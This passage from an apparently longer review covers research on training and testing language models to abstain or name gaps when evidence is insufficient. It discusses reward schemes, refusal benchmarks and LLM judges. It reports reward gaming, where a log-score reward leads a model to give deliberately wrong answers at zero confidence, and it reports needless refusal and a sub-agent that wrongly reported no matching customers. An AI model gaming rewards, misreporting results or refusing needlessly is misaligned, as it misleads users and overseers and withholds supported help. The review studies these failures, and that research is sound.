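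None of these reward schemes gives credit for a partial answer. A model that wrote "It's one of these two drugs, and the marking on the tablet will show which" would get a lower reward under Abstain-R1's scheme than one that wrote "I don't know" and asked for the marking.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also leave the decision about answering to someone else and train the model to state its confidence accurately. A method called RLCR does this by combining a reward for being right with the Brier score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

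reward = *o* − (*q* − *o*)²

where *o* is the outcome (1 or 0) and *q* the stated confidence, as before. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

With the Brier term, the model again gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, *p*. That reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model still gains by getting better at the task.

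Other ways of scoring confidence can favour deliberately wrong answers. A logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but its penalties are larger and have no limit. With natural logarithms, if a model has less than about a 65% chance of being right, its expected total reward is negative even when it states its confidence honestly. It can get zero instead by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

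*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compared two scoring rules for training a model on a toy task. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, which made its calibration perfect but its accuracy zero. With the Brier score, it got 34.4% right and had a calibration error of only 0.02.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that RLCR gives a model the right incentive but doesn't guarantee calibration, which can worsen when questions differ from the training data. Later training could also undo RLCR's effect, because raters tend to prefer answers without hedges. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), extends the Brier reward to the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

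### Rewarding better reasoning

Reasoning models often detect that something is missing and then keep reasoning. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that models identified the gap within about the first quarter of their reasoning. By contrast, the 83 human participants in an experiment spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

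The researchers' SURE reward subtracts up to half a point for reasoning that continues after the model first mentions missing information. If a model first mentions the gap in sentence 5 of 20 and correctly abstains at the end, it receives 1 − 0.5 × 15/20, or 0.625. If it instead stops and abstains at sentence 8, it receives about 0.81. A model could raise its reward by delaying its mention of the gap, but Tsvilodub and colleagues found no sign of this.

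Researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points, compared with 9 points under a reward that penalized all long reasoning.

A reward for correct responses alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points, although the paper's title credits the improvement to the reward for efficiency. The unanswerable questions in the training data probably account for most of the improvement, as they did for Shi and colleagues, while SURE mainly reduced computation. The test questions came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether abstention would also improve on other kinds of questions.

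Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, object that training on refusals can teach a model to refuse only in familiar settings. They instead trained models on about 70,000 comparisons to judge which of two solutions to a math problem had the more trustworthy reasoning, then gave them ordinary math training. Their 14-billion-parameter model beat one given only the ordinary training by 5.6 points of F1 for abstention on AbstentionBench and by 2.2 points on math. The abstention improvement is fairly modest, but it is hard to explain as memorized refusal because the comparisons didn't teach refusal and the benchmark's questions are varied.

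### Changing the names in the evidence

Checking the answer can avoid the need to retrain the model. Joren and colleagues' filter, for example, combines a judgement of whether the documents are sufficient with the model's confidence. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether the answer comes from the documents.

Their program replaces the names in the question and documents with invented ones and asks the model again. If the documents support the answer, the answer should change to match the new names. If the model was relying on what it learned in training about a famous name, the invented name should prevent this. The program does this three times, changes the names in the new answers back, and abstains if fewer than 60% of those answers agree with the original.

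In one example, the question is what position Gareth Bale played in his final season, and the passage mentions only that he spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" five times out of five, and a check for sufficient context also favored answering. When invented names replaced the real ones, the model answered "winger" once and replied twice that there was no information, so the program abstained.

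Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small. On 200 hard unanswerable questions, Twin Worlds abstained 71% of the time, compared with 11% for the sufficiency check and 9% for a check on whether repeated answers agreed. This comparison is unfair because the researchers chose questions on which those two checks had favored answering. The best of the other methods abstained 31% of the time.

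The results on complete datasets are more informative. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 abstained.

| Method | Unanswerable questions (FaithEval) | Questions with answers (MIRAGE) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Sufficiency check | 70.7% | 49.6% |
| Twin Worlds | 70.1% | 0.5% |

Twin Worlds caught about as many unanswerable questions as the sufficiency check and made hardly any needless refusals. Accuracy on MIRAGE rose from 91.3% to 93.0%. The main drawback is the extra computation, since each question requires at least four answers instead of one.

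Because the program needs no training examples, it can't overfit to them. But it works only when the answer depends on names that software can find and swap, so it doesn't cover math. The version Nguyen and colleagues tested recognizes people, organizations, places and dates. It would also need to recognize drugs and diseases to catch a model that names a specific disease when the page gives only the disease family.

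It would probably also miss false evidence. If a passage plainly names the wrong singer, the answer will repeat whatever name the passage gives.

### Telling another program why

A refusal can be useful to both people and other programs. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant for shopkeepers at the e-commerce company Shopify. A coordinating model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passes each request to a smaller specialist model, or sub-agent. When a sub-agent can't do the job, it reports one of four reasons: the request is ambiguous, information is missing, the sub-agent lacks the right tool, or the request belongs with another sub-agent. The coordinator can then ask the user, explain the limit or send the request elsewhere.

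One shopkeeper asked for male customers aged 30 to 50. The system has no filters for gender or age, but the original sub-agent searched customer tags for those words, and the assistant said there were no such customers. With EARS, the sub-agent reported that the filters were unavailable, and the assistant offered to sort customers in other ways.

EARS adds a channel for reporting problems, but the sub-agents learn to use it through fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues trained them on about 13,900 examples, of which 1,086 called for abstention. They labelled real requests with four language models and kept an abstention label only when all four agreed.

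Training raised the share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four reasons in the prompt, without training, raised it only to 70.5%. All of the gain from training came from the sub-agent that groups customers, where abstaining was the correct response to nearly a quarter of requests. Accuracy stayed at 75% for the sub-agent that reports sales figures, where abstaining was correct for fewer than 2% of requests, so training does not seem to have made that sub-agent less accurate.

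Experts also reviewed 2,000 real requests. When a sub-agent abstained, it was right 93% of the time, but sub-agents abstained on only 70% of the requests where they should have. A separate model checking every request might catch more of these, but Xie and colleagues estimate that it would cost about $90,000 for every 10 million requests, compared with a one-time cost of $3,293 to prepare the data and train EARS.

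Shopify's test requests came from the same service as the training data and fell into the same four categories. EARS is therefore good evidence that a company can train this behavior for a task it knows well, but it does not show what a sub-agent would do with a kind of request that nobody had labeled.

### What would settle whether it generalizes

A convincing experiment would test a model on kinds of shortfall left out of its training. Researchers could collect questions covering six kinds: no relevant document, one missing fact in a chain, a source that gives a category instead of the specific answer, an ambiguous question, an outdated source and conflicting sources. They would train a model on five kinds, test it on the sixth, and repeat until they had left out each kind once.

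For comparison, another copy of the model would train on all six kinds of shortfall. Suppose the original model handles 20% of the outdated sources correctly and the copy trained on all six kinds handles 90%. If the copy that never saw an outdated source in training reaches 80%, then training on the other five kinds was enough to produce most of the improvement. If it reaches only 30%, developers will need examples of every kind of shortfall they want a model to handle.

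The researchers would need to pair each insufficient case with a sufficient one on the same subject, so that a model couldn't score well just by refusing more often. They would also need a copy of the model trained for the same amount on answerable questions alone, since only that comparison revealed how much learning to abstain lowered Abstain-R1's performance. Training each copy several times would show whether a difference as small as that between 80.7% and 78.1% is more than random variation.

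Where the evidence supports part of an answer, the target response should give that part and identify the missing fact. Otherwise the experiment could show that caution generalizes even though the model discards what the evidence established. Twin Worlds could be tested the same way without training, which would show whether checking the source of an answer works better than a trained habit when evidence falls short in unfamiliar ways.

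Researchers should also vary how many kinds of shortfall the training includes. If performance on an unseen kind keeps improving as the number rises from one to five, a developer can expect more variety to help with shortfalls that nobody thought to include. If performance stays flat, the developer would do better to add checks and instructions for each particular use.

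## Whether tests measure the right behaviour

Developers can train or choose a model that responds well only if their tests identify good responses. But a test has to count some response as the right one, and the four views differ on which one, so the same answer can pass one test and fail another.

### One answer, four scores

For the student's three-part admissions question, the material covers the degree and the English score but not whether a 70% average is high enough. The table shows how four replies would score if 70% is in fact enough.

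| Reply | Exact match with the full answer | "Should abstain" label | Faithfulness | Part by part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers two parts and names the gap | Fail | Pass | 100% or 67% | 3 of 3 |
| Answers two parts and ignores the third | Fail | Unclear | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| "I don't know" | Fail | Pass | No claims to score | 1 of 3 |
| Answers two parts and guesses the third | Pass | Fail | 67% | 2 of 3 |

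Exact match compares the reply with a known full answer, so when the evidence is insufficient, only a lucky guess passes. *Composition Collapse* (2026) uses a strict rule of this kind, which marks a reply wrong if it gives only the correct year when the question also asked for the month.

An answer-or-abstain label applies to the whole question, so a test that uses one can't distinguish a useful partial answer from "I don't know". If the test's designers labeled the question answerable because the material covers most of it, both replies would fail.

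Faithfulness is the share of a reply's claims that the material supports. The partial answer gets 100% unless the metric counts the sentence about the gap as an unsupported claim, as RAGAS did in Mohammadi's pilot. A reply that mentioned only the degree would also get 100%, because faithfulness doesn't measure what a reply leaves out.

Of the four methods, Mohammadi's part-by-part grading is the fairest to partial answers. But a reply that ignores the third part gets the same marks as one that says the evidence doesn't cover it, so a test also needs a separate score for pointing out the gap.

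### Making questions unanswerable

Researchers usually make unanswerable questions by damaging answerable ones. *RefusalBench* (2025) builds one of its two sets from 100 questions that every frontier model tested answered correctly, so a model that fails on the damaged version is unlikely to have failed because the question was too hard. But human checkers passed only 93.1% of the items in that set and 88.3% in the other, which uses several documents per question.

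Kirichenko and colleagues made some of AbstentionBench's math and science questions by deleting everything before the final question. These questions give the model no evidence, so they don't test how it handles partial evidence. They also dropped one existing dataset because many of its "unanswerable" questions were answerable without any supporting passage.

### When a model learns the shortcut

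Qiu and colleagues tested what models learn from different kinds of "not enough information" examples. Their protocol, NEI-CAP, records how the researchers made each example. They applied it mainly to SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. They built five versions of the dataset that differ only in the evidence attached to the "not enough information" examples. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on each version and tested it on all five.

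The middle columns of the table give F1 scores for the "not enough information" label. The last column gives the share of 54 human-checked hard cases in which the model correctly classified the evidence as insufficient.

| Evidence in the training examples | F1 on the same kind | F1 on near misses | F1 on text from cited papers | Hard cases recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed "no evidence" marker | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
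| Unhelpful sentences from predictable positions | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Text about something else | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 | 21.6% |
| Near misses that share many words with the claim | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.561 | 69.1% |
| Text from cited papers without the decisive sentences | 0.578 | 0.508 | 0.578 | 67.9% |

The model trained on the marker got a perfect score by learning to spot the marker. On the hard cases, it called 87% of the claims supported and the rest refuted, and gave "not enough information" an average probability of 1.3%. Qiu and colleagues found the same drop from 1.000 to 0.000 in all 15 training runs across three models.

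A similar collapse occurred on HoVer, where checking a claim requires several facts. One claim was that Brett Herron's team competes in the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup. When one of the necessary facts was missing, a model trained on the marker still gave a 98.1% probability that the evidence supported the claim.

Training on all five kinds raised the share of hard cases that DeBERTa recognised to 91.5%. When trained on a mixture of only the three easy kinds (the first three rows), it recognised 17.8%, so varied training data helps only if it includes evidence that is close to sufficient.

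Bad training examples can also ruin an ability that a model already has. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 96.3% of the hard cases, partly because it overused the label "not enough information", choosing it for 45.3% of the test examples when 34.5% called for it. After training on the marker, it recognized 1.1% of the hard cases. After training on all five kinds, it recognized 85.6% and used the label about as often as it should.

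Two annotators checked 250 candidates for the hard set and found that the evidence supported or refuted the claim in 10.8% of them. Without this check, the test would have penalized models for correct answers.

Even valid test items can contain a shortcut. Another set, which people had also checked, used sentences taken from the same document as the real evidence. The DeBERTa model trained on the marker classified 89.8% of these items as insufficient, but none of the 54 hard cases. The evidence in this set was typically one short sentence, compared with about 11 sentences for the other hard examples, so the model may simply have learned to label short evidence insufficient. A basic classifier using features such as length and shared words could tell the two kinds apart 99.7% of the time.

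Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a separate score for each kind of insufficient evidence, including the worst one, along with how often the model wrongly calls a claim supported or refuted. They worked mostly with small classifiers on one dataset, so the exact scores may not carry over to a current assistant, but the shortcut could affect any test whose insufficient examples look different from its sufficient ones.

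### Pairs that differ by one fact

One way to reduce such differences is to delete a single piece of evidence from an answerable question. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) does this with 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives phrases or sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, then asks for new translations. In the puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"). Deleting that example removes a word needed for two of the questions and doesn't affect the others.

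Their Question Damage Score counts the questions that need a word found only in a given example. They deleted the highest-scoring example from each of the 53 puzzles, which damaged at least one question in 46 of them. For comparison, they also made versions with a randomly chosen example deleted. They told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to use only the examples provided and to write "N/A" for any question they couldn't answer.

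GPT-5.4 never abstained in response to a deletion, and Gemini did so on only two puzzles. Claude abstained on 11 puzzles after the targeted deletion and on 10 after the random one, so its abstentions depended little on whether the missing example mattered.

In 21 puzzles, Gemini also did at least as well on a version it had itself judged unsolvable as on the original. Majmudar and Filatova take this as a sign that it wasn't relying on the examples, but the evidence for this is weaker. Fourteen of the 21 were ties, which is unsurprising if Gemini got the damaged question wrong both times and the others right. The remaining seven were improvements, but some could be luck because each model attempted each version only once. Scores for the damaged questions alone would be more informative.

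Some of the damaged questions may also have been answerable, because a solver can sometimes work out a missing word from related forms. When Majmudar and Filatova asked the models to judge whether the 46 damaged puzzles could be solved, GPT-5.4 classified only 23 as unsolvable and Gemini classified 33. The published answers may also have been in the models' training data. A paired test therefore works best with invented facts, and its designers need to check that the remaining evidence doesn't reveal the deleted fact.

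### Finding where a failure starts

A fact-checking system that returns "not enough information" may have missed the evidence, misread it, or replaced a correct verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* separates these failures by following known evidence through each step for 293 claims. The tested system searches for passages, may search again, and sends at most eight to a 9-billion-parameter model that judges the claim. A rule-based program then changes poorly supported verdicts to "not enough information".

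The researchers first used small collections containing only evidence that human annotators had picked out. A single search gave the judge all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence. Because this left almost nothing to find, more elaborate search methods brought no consistent gain, even though they used two to nine times as many model calls.

The system still returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted. The judge had all the evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15, and the rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18.

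One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The judge found the sentence that refutes this and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it found no supporting passage. Another rule, which checks who said what when a claim contains a reporting verb, wrongly treated the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" as a reporting verb. From the final verdicts alone, both cases would look like an overcautious judge or a failed search.

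The researchers then gave the system all of Wikipedia. On the 65 Wikipedia claims labeled "not enough information", correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14, and nearly all the errors were definite verdicts. For 39 of these claims, the small collections had nothing on the subject, while Wikipedia had related passages. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that a system can recognize when evidence is absent and still fail when it is insufficient. However, nobody checked whether the new passages justified some of the definite verdicts.

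Some of the judge's abstentions also seem to reflect a stricter standard of proof than the annotators used. For example, the judge didn't treat evidence that a film is science fiction as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. This is reasonable, because some films are both. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't resolve this, because the disagreement is about which inferences to allow.

### Evidence that disagrees

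Faithfulness metrics often count a claim as supported if any document supports it. If one trial finds that a treatment works and another finds no effect, the claim "the treatment works" can still be scored as fully supported. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a metric that compares each claim in a response with each document separately and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.

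Their metric has two versions. One is the share of claims that have documents on both sides. The other is the average, over all claims, of

*c* / (*s* + *c*)

where *s* is the number of supporting documents and *c* the number of contradicting ones. Lower is better on both. "The treatment works" has one trial on each side, so it scores 1 on the first version and 0.5 on the second. "The trials disagree about whether the treatment works" should score 0 on both, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it.

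Using Gemini 3.5 Flash, Liu and colleagues correctly labeled whether documents conflicted over a claim in 93.5% of 2,293 cases. They examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the original datasets.

The final scores are less trustworthy. "Trial A found a benefit, and trial B found none" is a fair summary, but the metric may split it into two one-sided claims and penalize both. This may explain why detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and note conflicts raised Qwen3-32B's share of conflicting claims from 53.9% to 55.8%. The metric also gives a conspiracy website the same weight as an authoritative source. It can't penalize a bare refusal, which makes no claims, so a test would need to pair the metric with a measure of what the response leaves out.

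### What language models can grade

Language models are good at judging whether a response abstained. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a model's grades matched blind labels on 97.1% of 240 replies, compared with 83.8% for a text-matching program. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, a language model judge agreed with people about 96% of the time, both on whether the tested model detected the missing information and on whether it abstained.

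Partial responses are harder to score. The judge for the AgentAbstain test at first did not count an agent as abstaining if it did the safe parts of a task and stopped before the harmful step. Liu and colleagues revised the judge's instructions over three main rounds, after which its verdict differed from that of most human annotators on only 4 of 200 responses.

AbstentionBench's judge can count a hedged guess as an abstention if the caveat is clear enough. It could therefore credit "probably 20 milliliters, but I'm not certain" as an abstention on an unanswerable question, and mark a correct answer with the same caveat as a needless abstention on an answerable one. Human annotators distinguished full from partial abstention when they checked the judge, but the judge outputs only yes or no.

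The prompt for AbstentionBench's judge also includes a label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be wrong. The label could still sway the judge in borderline cases and make models look better than they are. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that models rarely abstain needlessly would be more convincing if the prompt had left out the label.

Judges can also be biased against hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, tended to mark answers down for expressing uncertainty. Newer judges may do better, but Mohammadi's judges still had trouble detecting when an answer slightly overstated its source.

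Using two judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a different type of judge had also declined to grade most of the cases that language models declined. Raw agreement can mislead too, because judges sometimes agree by chance. If two judges each label 90% of responses as abstentions at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero.

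### A test for partial evidence

A better test would ask the same question with several levels of evidence, as in the lovastatin example, but use a two-part question. Suppose a traveler asks about an invented place, "When does the last ferry leave Brannock this Sunday, and can I bring a dog?"

| Evidence supplied | What it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A page about birds on Brannock | Nothing | The departure time and the rule on dogs |
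| A timetable with winter and summer times but no dates | 17:40 or 19:10 | Which timetable applies, and the rule on dogs |
| This Sunday's timetable | 19:10 | The rule on dogs |
| This Sunday's timetable and the rule on dogs | 19:10, and dogs can travel | Nothing |
| This Sunday's timetable and two pages that disagree about dogs | 19:10, and the pages disagree | Which page is right |

The researchers would write several hundred such questions and give the pages similar lengths and vocabulary. They would check that a simple program couldn't identify the level of evidence from those features. Two people who didn't know the intended level would confirm what each set of pages supports. Each model would answer every version several times, because repeating identical requests changed 20 of 293 verdicts in the fact-checking study.

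The test would report three results separately:

- **Unsupported claims:** how often a response claims more than the evidence supports, including when it overstates a fact that the pages do contain. Hedged guesses would have their own count, because the four views disagree about whether they are mistakes.
- **Needless withholding:** how often a response leaves out something that the evidence supports and the traveler asked for.
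- **Gaps named:** how often a response identifies the missing fact, either in a statement or by asking for it. "I may be wrong" would earn nothing.

The last score should depend on the missing fact, not on a category such as "partial evidence". Qiu and colleagues' annotators chose the same category only 54.9% of the time when they agreed that evidence was insufficient. RefusalBench requires models to choose the right category, so it may penalize reasonable answers.

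Two judges from different companies would grade each response without knowing which model wrote it. People who also didn't know the model, or how the judges had graded, would then label every part where the judges disagreed and 300 randomly chosen parts where they agreed. If people found no mistakes by the judges in those 300, the judges would probably be wrong on fewer than 1% of the parts where they agreed.

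This test could settle disagreements about whether models make more unsupported claims when evidence is partial than when it is absent, whether telling a model to withhold unsupported answers makes it drop supported ones too, and whether models can identify the fact they need to ask for. It would still take an experiment with people to show whether readers notice when an answer states what is missing, or take hedges into account.

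The test couldn't settle how bad each mistake is. Suppose that over 100 questions, one model makes 5 unsupported claims and needlessly withholds 20 facts, while another makes 12 unsupported claims and withholds 4 facts. If every unsupported claim costs *W* and every withheld fact costs *M*, the more cautious model is better when

5*W* + 20*M* < 12*W* + 4*M*

or when an unsupported claim is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a withheld fact. A traveler who would be stranded overnight might think it is, while someone idly comparing ferry times might not. They could accept all the test results and still reasonably prefer different models.
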